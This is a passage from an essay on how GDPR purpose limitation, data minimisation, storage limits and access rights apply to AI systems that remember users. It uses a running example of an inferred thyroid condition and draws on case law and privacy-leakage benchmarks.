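Suppose the provider told Hanneke in March that it would use her chats to answer her questions, and mentioned no other purpose. The provider now holds the note "Wakes at four most nights" and is considering four uses for it.

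| Later use | Link to answering her questions | Would she expect it? | What could happen to her | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers, such as late starts on a work trip | Close, because she asked for help with the trip | Yes, if she knows the assistant has a memory | A poor suggestion that she can ignore | Compatible |
| A shopping suggestion for blackout curtains | Close if she asked what might help, weak if a shop pays for the mention | Only if she asked | She buys something she doesn't need, and the shop may learn why | Depends on whether she asked |
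| Advertising aimed at people who sleep badly | Very weak | No | Firms sell to her when she is tired and worried | Incompatible |
| Training the shared model | Indirect, through a better product for everyone | Doubtful | The model may retain something she wrote, which is hard to undo | Disputed |

The table leaves out the nature of the data because it is the same in every row. The note about waking at four is fairly harmless by itself. Once the system combines it with the question about levothyroxine, it becomes part of a health inference, which counts against all four uses. Article 9 would then require Hanneke's explicit consent even for a compatible use.

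In the Working Party's example of a shopping suggestion, an organic vegetable shop wants to send its customers offers for its own dairy products, based on what they have bought. The shop can't assume that this is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, and has to work through the compatibility factors. But if Hanneke asks what might help her sleep, recommending curtains simply answers her question.

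Advertising is the easiest of the four uses to judge. According to CMO's report of the 2013 opinion, companies "almost always" need specific, explicit consent to use people's information in big data projects. The CJEU's later Facebook judgment also suggested that personalised advertising needs consent.

Training is the hardest use to judge. The provider would probably rely on *Digi* and argue that improving the model serves Hanneke's contract just as testing served Digi's customers. But Digi was repairing a service for the same people whose data it copied, and it could delete the copy afterwards. Training changes the model for all users, and the provider can't simply delete a sentence from the weights. The CJEU also noted that nothing in the case file suggested that Digi's data were sensitive, whereas a year of private chats includes sensitive data. The provider would have a much stronger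 case if it first removed names and health details and offered an easy opt-out. The Irish authority's objection to training on private messages suggests that regulators won't accept every claim that training is just maintenance.

The provider could avoid the compatibility test by announcing all four uses in March, since none of them would then be new. It would still need a legal basis for each. Hanneke would have a longer notice to read, but she could refuse each use separately.

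The test in Article 6(4) is hard to apply to the overnight merging. It compares an old purpose with a new one, but the background process writes "probably has an underactive thyroid" without a specific new purpose, in case the line becomes useful. The provider could say that the purpose is still to give better answers, but Hanneke wouldn't expect a question about coffee to lead to a diagnosis.

### Purposes for trained models

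The GDPR's purpose limits apply to Hanneke's data only while it is personal data. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (January 2024), argues that this leaves a serious gap, because the GDPR limits the purposes of data but not the purposes of models trained on that data.

In their example, researchers at a university hospital collect voice recordings and medical records from psychiatric patients, who volunteer because they want to improve treatment. The researchers train a model that predicts depression or anxiety from the sound of a voice, using methods that leave nothing about any one patient in the weights. The weights are then anonymous, so the GDPR doesn't cover them, and the hospital can sell the model to an insurance company, which runs it on calls to its hotline. Alternatively, the hospital could hand over the anonymised recordings and records, and the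 insurer could train its own model.

Suppose a model was trained on patients' recordings for a study but no longer contains their personal data, and an insurer uses it to score callers who were not in the study. The GDPR applies again when the insurer scores a particular caller, but callers who need insurance can hardly refuse consent, and the purpose for which the patients gave their recordings does not bind the insurer. The GDPR's purpose limitation rule can't deal with this because it protects people against misuse of their own data, and the insurer is not using the patients' data.

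Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to prove what the dataset's original purposes were and keep to them. Before training, the developer would also assess how others might reuse the model, including in unintended ways. If any of those uses carried a high risk, the developer would have to enter the model in a public register and get an authority's decision before releasing the weights for anyone to download. The authority could instead insist on "hosted access", which lets outsiders query the model while the developer keeps the weights and controls who uses the model.

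This argument is strong for models built from many people's data. The assistant's provider could use millions of chats to train a small model that estimates someone's chance of thyroid disease from how they write about sleep. If the weights were anonymous, the insurer that bought the model could use it on Hanneke's mother, who has never used the assistant. Existing law offers some protection, because the training uses personal data and has to pass the compatibility test. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that companies apply the test themselves, with vague criteria and little enforcement. The EDPB's December 2024 opinion, which came out after their paper, adds a little protection by requiring developers to show that their models are anonymous.

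The argument is much weaker for a user model. Hanneke's notes, her embedding and any adapter trained on her chats remain personal data in the provider's hands, so the limits on their use still apply. If the provider sold her adapter to an insurer, the sale would be further processing under the existing rule, and plainly incompatible with the purpose of answering her questions.

The remedy would be hard to apply to the shared model behind her assistant. Its training text comes from a vast number of sources, and people wrote and collected it for many different reasons. A strict reading of the first rule would make it almost impossible for a developer to train such a model, while a loose reading would let the developer declare "answering questions" as the purpose and carry on as before.

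### The case for broad purposes

Many people think narrow purposes are wrong for general-purpose systems. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier note that most earlier writers on big data considered it incompatible with purpose limitation, because the appeal of big data is that it leads to unexpected findings.

The same argument applies to everyday uses of assistants. Someone who mentions a nut allergy while asking for a recipe will want the assistant to remember it when booking a restaurant or ordering an in-flight meal. No list of purposes written in advance would contain every such use, and few people would read a legal document long enough to attempt it. The Working Party itself warned that very detailed, legalistic descriptions can be counterproductive. In *Digi*, the CJEU also recognised that companies need "a degree of flexibility" in managing data they already hold.

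These are good reasons to let an assistant deal with many topics, but doing so doesn't require a broad purpose. "Answering this user's own requests" covers the recipe, the restaurant and the flight. It excludes advertising, sales to insurers and training a shared model, because there the provider uses the data for somebody else's benefit or for a different product. The provider can state this purpose in March without predicting that Hanneke's thyroid will come up later.

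The purpose is still too broad in one respect. Drafting an email to Joost is also one of Hanneke's own requests, so the purpose does not prevent the assistant from telling him that she missed a deadline because of her thyroid.

### Do assistants reveal facts only where they fit?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains what would be wrong with that email. People share information under the norms of a particular setting, and passing it on against those norms violates their privacy. A doctor may properly learn about Hanneke's thyroid, but a colleague may not.

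*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this theory. The researchers invented ten people, with an average of 147 remembered facts each, and gave each person about 45 tasks, such as writing to a loan officer to apply for a bank loan. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task, imitating three kinds of people, from those who guard their privacy fiercely to those who don't care about it. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. Each model they tested then received all of a person's facts and wrote the message for the task, and another model checked which facts the message revealed.

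The violation score is the share of a person's facts that the model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, across all the tasks and five attempts at each. This measure is strict, because a fact with a 5% chance of being revealed in one attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of being revealed at least once in five. The completeness score is the average share of necessary facts that the model included.

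| Model | Facts revealed where they didn't belong | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but also left out more than half of what the messages needed. Instructions to respect privacy didn't solve this, because the models tended to share everything or nothing. GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of facts after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks, with a single attempt at each. An assistant that reveals little in any one email may therefore still reveal a lot over a year.

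These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later results vary widely. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for a related fault, in which memories from one part of a user's life distort answers about another. The median failure rate was 53%, with GPT-5.2 at 4% and a reasoning version of Qwen3 at 91%. The worst combination was memories about education with questions about health. The researchers searched for difficult cases and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers went wrong, so ordinary users would see fewer failures. Failures fell by a factor of between two and twelve when the researchers swapped the memories for those from other test cases, which shows that the original memories were causing them.

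Training can reduce violations considerably. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that kept violations on the CIMemories test below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the same small model without it. But training for other goals can have the opposite effect. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model fine-tuned to be helpful may start adding private details unprompted, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *BenchPreS* tests whether models hold back a user's remembered preferences in messages to third parties. It found that the models that followed preferences most closely also applied them more often where they didn't belong.

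### Compartments and purpose tags

Engineers can also restrict which memories reach the model. The mildest restriction is to sort them under headings. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped memories under eleven headings, including health, employment, finance and schedule, but still gave the model all of them. In tests on seven models with the PersistBench cases, fixed headings reduced leakage by 5.7 percentage points on average. When the sorting model could add its own headings, such as "family", the reduction was 8.8 points, and the models also made slightly better use of relevant memories.

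That is a useful gain for such a simple change, but average leakage had started at 56.2%, so nearly half the cases still failed. The model still has access to the memories under every heading. Some memories, such as Hanneke's tiredness at work, also belong under two headings. And headings can't help when the unwanted detail belongs under the relevant one. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts the office needed, plus others it didn't need.

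A stricter design removes unsuitable memories before the model sees them. The idea is older than chat assistants. "Hippocratic databases" tagged each piece of data with its allowed purposes at collection and checked every query against the tags, according to *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026). *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) applies a similar check to AI agents. An agent may read a stored item only if the item isn't too sensitive for that agent, the user has access to it, it falls within the agent's scope, and the purpose of the current task is on the approved list.

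A database query can include a stated purpose, but Hanneke types only "Help me plan Thursday", so the system has to infer the purpose from her words. In *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a language model reads the request and classifies it by type of use and by whom it concerns. A memory withheld from one request remains available for others. The language model has less discretion in *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), where it only labels each memory, for instance by whom it is about and how certain it is, and fixed rules then determine whether the memory may enter the prompt. With such a system, a provider could label the thyroid line as an unconfirmed guess about health and keep all such guesses out of travel planning.

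Strict filters can also remove what the user needs. When Hannoon and colleagues passed on only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question's, leakage fell from 56.2% to 24.4%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. Similarity is a poor guide to whether a memory suits the purpose, since a memory can resemble a question without being appropriate to it. Pulipaka and colleagues got better results when a language model chose the memories. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, and failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%.

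The system may also infer something sensitive by combining harmless memories. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduced MemJoin, a benchmark for this risk. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that in one of the systems tested, masking the values in retrieved memories reduced disclosure from 13.9% of cases to none. It also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed from 20.2% to 5.2%.

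Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, offers a more precise rule for inferences, but it restricts audiences rather than purposes. Each memory carries a list of the people who were present when the system recorded it, and anything the system derives from several memories may reach only the people who are on every memory's list. In 10,000 simulated histories with several participants, no forbidden item entered the model's input when the rule was applied, whereas 82% of inputs contained at least one without it.

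The same rule would work for purposes. Suppose the provider tagged Hanneke's March note about sleep for health questions and travel planning, and her June question about levothyroxine for health questions only. The assistant could then use an inference drawn from both only for health questions, so it would plan her trip without looking for a pharmacy. But Liu's result depends on correct labels, and a system can record who was in a conversation far more reliably than it can judge the purpose of a remark about coffee.

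## How much data may the model keep, and for how long?

Purpose tags control what the assistant does with Hanneke's notes, but they don't limit how many it keeps or for how long. The principles of data minimisation and storage limitation are supposed to do that, though neither sets a specific number of notes or months.

### Necessary for which purpose?

Under the GDPR, whether data is necessary depends on the purpose, so a note can be necessary for one purpose and excessive for another. To plan a work trip, the assistant may need to know that Hanneke prefers late starts, but it doesn't need to know why. If the purpose is as vague as "to personalise your experience", almost any note counts as necessary.

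*Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) examines how data minimisation applies to personalisation, dividing it into relevance, adequacy and necessity. A shop that asks for a full date of birth to recommend products is collecting irrelevant data, although the same data would be relevant if the shop gave astrological advice. Adequacy can require a company to collect more data, for instance when it has so little about a group of people that its results are wrong for them. Necessity can only reduce the amount, because a company that could get similar results with less personal data may not process the rest.

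Biega and Finck point out that a search engine or a video site can work without any personal data, for example by recommending whatever is popular. Personal data make the results better, so the company has to say how much improvement it is aiming for. But they think a purpose such as "to provide personalised video recommendations" would very likely be specific enough. A well-drafted purpose can therefore be lawful without limiting the amount of data.

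*Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022) reports that the EDPB applies minimisation to the amount, type and level of detail of data, and to later use and access as well as collection. The assistant could keep Hanneke's June conversation word for word, the line "asked about levothyroxine and coffee", or only "prefers a hotel near a pharmacy". Any of the three could lead to the same booking. The last reveals the least, though it still hints at an illness.

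Storage limitation also depends on the purpose, and works best when the purpose ends. In *Digi*, the Court of Justice of the European Union could find that the company had kept its test database too long because the tests were over. Biega and Finck mention a Spanish bank that the national authority fined in 2020 for processing customer data for sixteen years after the business relationship had ended. The purpose of an assistant's memory is to answer the user's requests, and that purpose lasts until she closes her account. Without another limit, the assistant could still have a note from Hanneke's first week twenty years later.

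### What the Court rejected in *Schrems v Meta*

The main judgment on how much data a company may use for personalisation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), usually called *Schrems v Meta*. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had not mentioned his sexual orientation on Facebook but received advertising aimed at gay people. Meta had collected information about his visits to other companies' websites through "Like" buttons and similar tools on those sites.

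The Court held that data minimisation forbids a company to aggregate and analyse all the personal data it obtains, on and off its platform, for targeted advertising without a time limit and without distinguishing between kinds of data. According to a summary by the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, a controller may not collect data in a general and indiscriminate way, and storing users' data indefinitely for targeted advertising is always disproportionate. National courts must decide whether a particular, limited period is justified.

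Personalised advertising can still be lawful, but according to Pinsent Masons' *EU court ruling considers how GDPR applies to social media*, the company has to limit the period over which it collects data to what is strictly necessary, and keep the data only as long as the specific purpose requires. PPC Land's *CJEU limits Meta's data use for ads* adds that data minimisation applies whatever the legal basis. A user's consent to an assistant's memory therefore doesn't permit unlimited memory. Even if Hanneke's consent is valid, the provider has to show that it needs each kind of data it keeps.

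Schrems had also spoken about his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation, such as data from other websites, to personalise advertising. So if Hanneke mentioned a thyroid condition in a public talk, her assistant's provider could not treat that as permission to look for more signs of illness in her private chats.

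The case then returned to the Austrian Supreme Court, which in *6 Ob 189/24y* (2025) overturned part of the lower courts' decisions and ordered Meta to stop processing Schrems's data for personalised advertising. It also barred Meta from using data about his visits to other websites without his agreement to the specific use, except for technical data needed to display parts of a page. These orders protect only Schrems and don't establish how many months of data would be acceptable for other companies.

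### Does the judgment apply beyond advertising?

A provider of an assistant could argue that the Court's ruling doesn't apply to it. The Court's answer mentions only targeted advertising, and the question was extreme. noyb's *CJEU*, a page by the privacy group that Schrems founded, quotes the Court as being asked whether a platform may use *all* the data it holds, with no limit on time or type. A company could lose on that question and still be entitled to keep a great deal. datenrecht.ch also connects the Court's strictness to the seriousness of the intrusion. Much of the intrusion came from tracking outside the platform, which National Law Review's *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data* (2024) treats as the centre of the case. An assistant that remembers what Hanneke typed into it intrudes less than a company that tracks her across the web, and its memory is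 meant to help her.

But the rule the Court applied comes from Article 5, which covers all processing, not just advertising. *The Data Brief*, published by the London barristers' chambers 5 Essex, traces the ban on indiscriminate collection to a 2022 judgment about a tax authority. If the ban applies to both a tax authority and Facebook, it probably applies to a chat assistant too.

The best reading is probably that every controller must set some time limit and distinguish between types of data, but how strict it must be on both depends on how intrusive the processing is and whom it benefits. On that reading, a provider that keeps every chat forever and lets the assistant draw on all of them for any request is probably in breach, even if it shows no adverts. Its case is weaker still if it also collects the user's mailbox, location and search history, because it then holds a record much like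 Meta's. A provider that deletes notes about finished tasks and stores no guesses about health has a good defence.

An archive of old chats that only Hanneke reads is easier to justify, as it was under the contract basis. Biega and Finck similarly argue that storing every rating is appropriate for people who rate films to keep a diary of what they have seen. They suggest keeping such data separate and not using them for personalisation.

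### Calculating how much is enough

A company has to decide whether to keep 50 items about each person or 5,000. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to calculate how much data is needed, by tying the purpose of the processing to a measure of performance. For a recommender system, that measure can be the difference between the ratings it predicts and the ratings people actually give.

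Let error(*n*) be the error when the system uses *n* items about each person, error(all) the error when it uses everything available, and *t* the loss of quality that counts as acceptable. The company keeps the smallest *n* for which

error(*n*) ≤ error(all) + *t*.

Here is an invented example. A video site has 1,000 viewing records for each user and measures its error with different amounts.

| Items kept per user | Error | Within 0.01 of the best? |
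|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | No |
| 50 | 0.90 | No |
| 200 | 0.885 | Yes |
| 1,000 (all) | 0.88 | Yes |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the error may be at most 0.89. Of the amounts tested, 200 items is the smallest that meets this limit, and 50 is too few. The other 800 reduce the error by only 0.005, so the site should delete them. If the tolerance were 0.02, 50 items would be enough. How much data the site may keep therefore depends on the tolerance, which the GDPR doesn't specify.

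The errors in the table are averages over all users, so they can stay low even if the reduction works badly for some people. Suppose the cut to 200 items makes no difference to nine users in ten and raises the error of the tenth by 0.05. The average rises by only 0.005, which is within the tolerance, but one user in ten gets noticeably worse recommendations. Biega and colleagues therefore define a second version in which the inequality has to hold for each user separately, and 200 items are not enough to satisfy it.

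People with unusual tastes are the most likely to get worse recommendations when quality is measured by the average. If someone watches what millions of others watch, a few videos are enough to place them in the right group. Hanneke watches talks about insomnia, bookkeeping tutorials and a lot of speed skating, so a small sample could easily miss one of her interests. The per-user version protects the quality of her recommendations but makes the site keep more data. As Biega and colleagues define it, *n* is the same for everyone, so the site would have to keep more data about all its users to serve a few of them well. It could instead keep more only about users with unusual tastes, who would then get the same service as others but less privacy.

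### The experiments on film ratings

Biega and colleagues tested these ideas on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings on a scale from 0.5 to 5 stars. They selected about 2,500 people with at least 45 ratings each and gave the system all the ratings from 70% of them. For each of the others, they gave it only 1, 3, 7, 15 or at most 100 ratings, then checked its predictions against ratings they had held back.

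One of the two algorithms represents people and films as vectors, much like the video site's *u* and *v*. Keeping only seven randomly chosen ratings per person removed about 90% of the available data, but this algorithm's average error rose only from 0.818 to 0.843, and the quality of its top ten recommendations hardly changed. The error of the other algorithm, which looks for people with similar ratings, rose more, from 0.915 to 1.013.

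The choice of data also mattered. When the vector algorithm used only each person's favourite films, its error rose from 0.886 with one film to 0.999 with fifteen. The researchers suspect that favourites show only one side of someone's taste, so adding more of them makes the picture more lopsided. Keeping more data about people can evidently make a company's service to them worse.

Although the average loss was small, some people lost a lot. Losses varied most among people with few ratings and among those who resembled few other users. But these and other user characteristics explained at most about 40% of the variation in losses, and usually much less, so the company could not easily have predicted who would lose the most. Biega and colleagues write that people whom the system already served badly would be harmed most, but in their data, people with lower errors at the start tended to lose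 more. They also think it plausible that minimisation hurts marginalised groups, but they did not test this.

These were small experiments from 2020 with simple algorithms, and the system still had the full ratings of most users. They show that a system can work with little data from newcomers once it has a lot from many others, but not that a site could delete 90% of everybody's data. The reduced profiles were also not anonymous. When profiles were cut to seven random ratings, knowing roughly two of the films was enough, on average, to single out one person.

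### Why companies can't just apply the formula

A company can calculate error(all) only if it already has all the data, so it would have to collect them to prove that it doesn't need them. Biega and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. Biega and Finck describe a possible solution by Shanmugam and colleagues, a method that predicts from the results so far when more data will stop helping. A provider could also run the comparison on volunteers and apply the result to everyone else.

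Biega and Finck describe several other obstacles. Different measures of quality often disagree, and companies tend to measure satisfaction by convenient substitutes such as clicks. On a site that counts clicks, showing Hanneke an alarming video about thyroid disease at four in the morning could count as a success. How much data is necessary also depends on the algorithm, so a company that wants more data has a reason to choose a system that needs more. It could even pick a large set of data in which every item seems necessary, although a different, smaller set would work as well. An outside auditor would find this very hard to detect. Because one person's data help train the system for others, deleting them can also change other people's results.

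Biega and Finck still conclude that data minimisation is feasible but needs more concrete guidance from the authorities. They are less sure that companies can automate it, because measuring compliance may often be too costly.

Another weakness of the formula, for a model like Hanneke's, is that it ranks data by how useful they are and ignores how sensitive they are. Her question about levothyroxine may predict her behaviour better than a hundred remarks about spreadsheets, in which case the formula would keep it. A company would first have to remove the data it has no right to use, then apply the formula to the rest.

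An assistant also has no single error to measure, so its provider could count both how often people have to repeat themselves and how often an old note makes an answer worse. It could compare these counts among volunteers given versions that keep notes for three months, a year or indefinitely. If people with the one-year version repeated themselves barely more often than people with the indefinite one, the provider would struggle to justify keeping notes for longer than a year.

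### Does more context make assistants better and fairer?

Providers can reply that all these limits make their products worse. An assistant with detailed data about Hanneke can give her short, relevant answers. If it has little data, it will treat her like the average user, which is hardest on people who are far from average.

Which facts an assistant keeps about a user matters more than how many it keeps. With an assistant, unlike a film recommender, one fact can matter more than all the others. If the assistant loses the record of a nut allergy, the average quality of its answers will barely change, but the user could be seriously harmed. That justifies keeping the allergy, but not the other 2,000 things the user has said. Biega and Finck cite studies of search, translation and image recognition in which each further batch of data helped less than the one before. Too much memory can also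 make answers worse, as Pulipaka and colleagues found when memories from one part of a user's life distorted answers about another. But crude cuts don't solve this, since Hannoon and colleagues' strict filter made models miss most of the memories that would have helped.

The claim about fairness is harder to dismiss, because systems often work badly for groups that are rare in their data, and a company that has deleted all data on its users' gender or origin can't easily check whether it treats those users equally. Biega and Finck take this seriously, since Article 5 doesn't rank minimisation above fairness or accuracy.

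But a company can mostly meet this need by collecting data about groups, for training and testing, from people who have agreed to it and for a limited time, rather than keeping a permanent file on every user. An assistant can also ask for context when it needs it. Biega and colleagues also see a disadvantage for minorities, who would have to hand over more data than other people to get the same service.

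### Protective defaults and feeds without profiling

Most people never change their settings, so the defaults determine much of what a company collects. Under Article 25, a controller must by default process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers the amount of data, the extent of the processing, the storage period and who has access. The Irish Data Protection Commission presses for such defaults in its talks with AI companies.

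Whether Article 25 allows memory to be on by default depends on what the service is for. If Hanneke signed up for a general chat assistant, a lasting record of her health isn't necessary, and the provider should leave that memory off until she asks for it. If she paid for a companion advertised as remembering her, some memory is necessary from the start. Even then, the default could be modest, such as keeping ordinary notes for a few months and offering longer storage as a choice.

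The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on 17 September, are more specific about recommender systems. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling. The EDPB says platforms should present the options equally, without nudging people towards the profiled feed. While someone is using the feed without profiling, the platform should not continue to collect and process personal data to profile them.

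Under the guidelines, if Hanneke chose the unprofiled feed, a video site should stop updating her vector *u* as well as stop using it to rank videos. Otherwise, she would see a neutral feed while the site learned as much about her as before. The site could still record where she paused a film, since letting her resume it is a separate purpose. It would also need a reason to keep the old vector. It could easily justify keeping it for a few weeks in case she switches back, but would struggle to justify keeping it for years.

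The DSA bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with special category data. The EDPB also explains in the guidelines that this ban applies even where the GDPR would allow the processing. Even if Hanneke explicitly consented to a platform's use of her health data, the platform couldn't use the data to target adverts at her.

The reasoning about collection in these passages fits a private chat assistant well, although they don't cover one directly because it has no feed. Once Hanneke has switched memory off, the provider no longer has a purpose that makes it necessary to keep extracting notes from her chats.

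### Expiry and selective forgetting

It makes more sense to give each kind of note in the user model its own storage period, based on how long it stays useful. A single period for the whole model would be too long for some notes and too short for others. The GDPR sets no figures, so the periods below are only illustrations.

| Note about Hanneke | When is it no longer needed? | A defensible default |
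|---|---|---|
| Hotel and train times for the work trip | When she is back | Delete a week later |
| Details for an email to Joost | When she has sent it | Delete after a month |
| "Likes emails short and polite" | When her taste changes | Ask her again after a year |
| "Probably has an underactive thyroid" | It was never needed | Don't store it |

Large companies already use automatic expiry. In 2019, Google introduced automatic deletion of search and location data after 3 or 18 months, and in 2020 it made automatic deletion the default for new users. Biega and Finck take this as a hint that recent data may be enough in practice. There is some experimental support for this in earlier work by Wen and colleagues, cited by Biega and colleagues, where a vector-based recommender still did well with ratings from only the last one to seven days. But in Biega and colleagues' own experiments, the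 most recent ratings did no better than a random sample, possibly because the films used to test the predictions came from the person's whole history.

Engineers have also proposed gradual forgetting. Gu and colleagues borrow a curve from the psychology of human memory. A note's strength is *e*^(−λ*t*), where *t* is the number of days since something last reinforced the note and λ sets the speed of forgetting. If the provider chooses λ so that the strength halves every 90 days, and deletes a note when its strength falls below 0.1, a note that nothing reinforces would disappear after about 300 days.

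However, using a note can count as reinforcement. If the assistant consults the thyroid line whenever Hanneke plans a trip, the clock restarts, and the wrong guess stays for as long as the assistant keeps acting on it. A correct note about an allergy that comes up only once a year would be gone before anyone needed it. A provider could avoid both problems by restarting the clock only when Hanneke herself says something that supports the note, and by letting her mark important facts as permanent. Gu and colleagues also allow for immediate deletion on request or when a note contains sensitive data. Immediate deletion would suit health inferences better than slow decay.

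Gu and colleagues, who work for China Mobile, tested their system on data from the company's marketing and service assistant. They used two sets of more than 430,000 interaction records each, one from a single province and one from 31. Selective forgetting made retrieval 1.31 times as fast and removed all the content that they classed as dangerous. It kept "more than 70%" of the high-value content, so it may have lost more than a quarter of what was worth keeping. It is also much harder to tell what is valuable in a year of private conversations than in customer-service records.

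To satisfy storage limitation, the provider has to delete an old note or make it truly anonymous. Lowering the note's strength isn't enough by itself, because if the assistant only stops retrieving the note, the provider still has it and could bring it back by changing a setting.

Rewritten summaries are the hardest form of memory to give an expiry date. If the provider deletes every summary after a year, but the background process writes a new one each night from the one before, the current file is never more than a day old, while the line "often tired, probably thyroid-related" passes from version to version indefinitely. To prevent this, the provider would have to record when Hanneke last said something that supports each line, and delete the line when that date is too far back. The vector *u* is easier to limit, because the site can recalculate it using only her last 200 videos.

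## What can a person see and correct?

Hanneke can't challenge the line about her thyroid until she knows it exists. Article 15 gives her a right of access, which she can use without giving a reason. The provider has to confirm whether it processes data about her and, if it does, give her a copy. It also has to tell her why it uses the data, what kinds it holds, who has received them, how long it expects to keep them, and where it got any it didn't collect from her. For certain automated decisions, it must also explain the logic.

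According to the EDPB's *Right of access* (2025), people should get "the actual data, not just summaries". The first copy is free, and the controller usually has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. It can refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, and the Commission has proposed widening these grounds.

The provider should name the actual recipients of a person's data where it can. datenrecht.ch reports that the EDPB included this in its final access guidelines of March 2023, following the CJEU's case law, and that a long list of recipients doesn't make a request excessive. If the assistant sent Hanneke's search for a hotel near a pharmacy to another company in a form linked to her, the provider should name that company.

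The most useful thing to know about an inference is its source. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, argued in its *Submission to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2020) that a controller must describe the data from which it generated an inference, and hand them over if it still has them. The CJEU later strengthened that argument by ruling that Article 14 also covers data a controller generates itself. On this reading, Hanneke would learn which chats led to the thyroid line, and would probably spot the mistake at once, since she knows whose tablets they are.

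### What counts as a copy

In December 2018 a man in Austria asked CRIF, a credit reporting company, for a copy of his data, including the emails and database extracts that contained it. CRIF sent him a summary list. In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), the CJEU held that a person is entitled to "a faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all their data. A general description or a list of categories does not count as a copy. The right covers the data rather than the documents containing it, but the company must supply extracts or even whole documents if the person can't effectively use their other rights without them.

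The Court also counted assessments of someone's creditworthiness as personal data. So when a provider gives Hanneke what she typed, it can't withhold its conclusions about her.

The CJEU added that context is essential when a company has generated data from other data, or when an empty field reveals something about the person. Suppose Hanneke has never mentioned a partner, and the assistant therefore records that she lives alone. On a printout, that line would look like a fact, so she would need to know that the assistant inferred it from what she hadn't said.

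Custers and Vrabec (2024), in *Tell me something new*, conclude that the right of access only partially covers inferences and profiles. They argue that a narrow reading would tell people little they didn't already know, while a broad one could expose trade secrets and other people's private lives. After *F.F.*, "partially" seems too cautious for a sentence stored under Hanneke's name. The Court's answer was to balance the rights involved, and the person should still receive some information.

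Joost also has a right of access, but the provider may be unable to find his data unless he can supply something like an email address. The line about him says that he takes credit for Hanneke's work and that she finds him intimidating, so it is also about her. The EDPB suggests blacking out names in such cases, but Joost could easily guess hers.

The amount of explanation that a copy needs depends on the form of the user model.

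| Form | What a bare copy shows | What would make it intelligible |
|---|---|---|
| Saved entries | The notes | When the system wrote each one, and from which chat |
| Searchable chat history | Every conversation | Which chats the system retrieved, and what it concluded from them |
| Rewritten summary | The current text | Which remarks support each line |
| Embedding | A few hundred numbers | What the site predicts from them, and which videos led to the prediction |
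| Adapter | Tens of thousands of numbers | How answers differ with the adapter and without it |
| Digital twin | Settings and forecasts | Units, normal ranges, and which values somebody measured |

The memory page in an app's settings doesn't necessarily satisfy Article 15, because it may show less than the product stores. Researchers have measured this difference.

### Making a row of numbers intelligible

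Suppose a video site represents Hanneke by the vector *u* = (0.8, −0.3) and a video about insomnia by *v* = (0.9, −0.2). Real vectors have many more coordinates, but two are enough here. The match is

0.8 × 0.9 + (−0.3) × (−0.2) = 0.78.

Rotating every vector in the system by 90 degrees changes Hanneke's to (0.3, 0.8) and the video's to (0.2, 0.9), but their match is still 0.06 + 0.72 = 0.78. Each person would get the same recommendations as before, although all the numbers describing Hanneke have changed. Her numbers have meaning only in relation to the videos' numbers, so she would learn nothing from a printout of *u* alone.

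The Open Rights Group argued that embeddings fall within the right of access, and that a company can't withhold data on the grounds that it sees no use for them. It also pointed out that companies can easily supply code-books, which explain what their variables mean, because they need them for their own compliance. A code-book works well for a customer label such as "C2" but badly for an embedding, because nobody assigned a meaning to the embedding's coordinates.

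The site can instead explain the vector in plain language. It could tell Hanneke that it ranks her in the top 2% of users for interest in sleep problems, mainly because of eleven videos she watched after midnight in March. It would identify those videos by recalculating *u* without them and checking how far her ranking fell. The consultation draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2022) says that a company may have to explain codes and other raw data. Since *F.F.* requires a copy that is both faithful and intelligible, the site should provide both the numbers and the explanation.

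Häuselmann distinguishes between legal rules that companies break, rules that nobody can enforce, and rules that fail to protect people because they don't fit the situation. The right of access would belong in the last group if a person who used it received only a page of decimals.

Hanneke could ask the assistant what it knows about her and get a fluent reply within seconds, but the language model composes that reply afresh and may omit or invent things. If the memory contains the thyroid line and the reply covers only her working hours and her taste in emails, she has received roughly what CRIF sent. A generated description can help her understand the copy if someone has checked it against the stored data, but it can't replace the copy.

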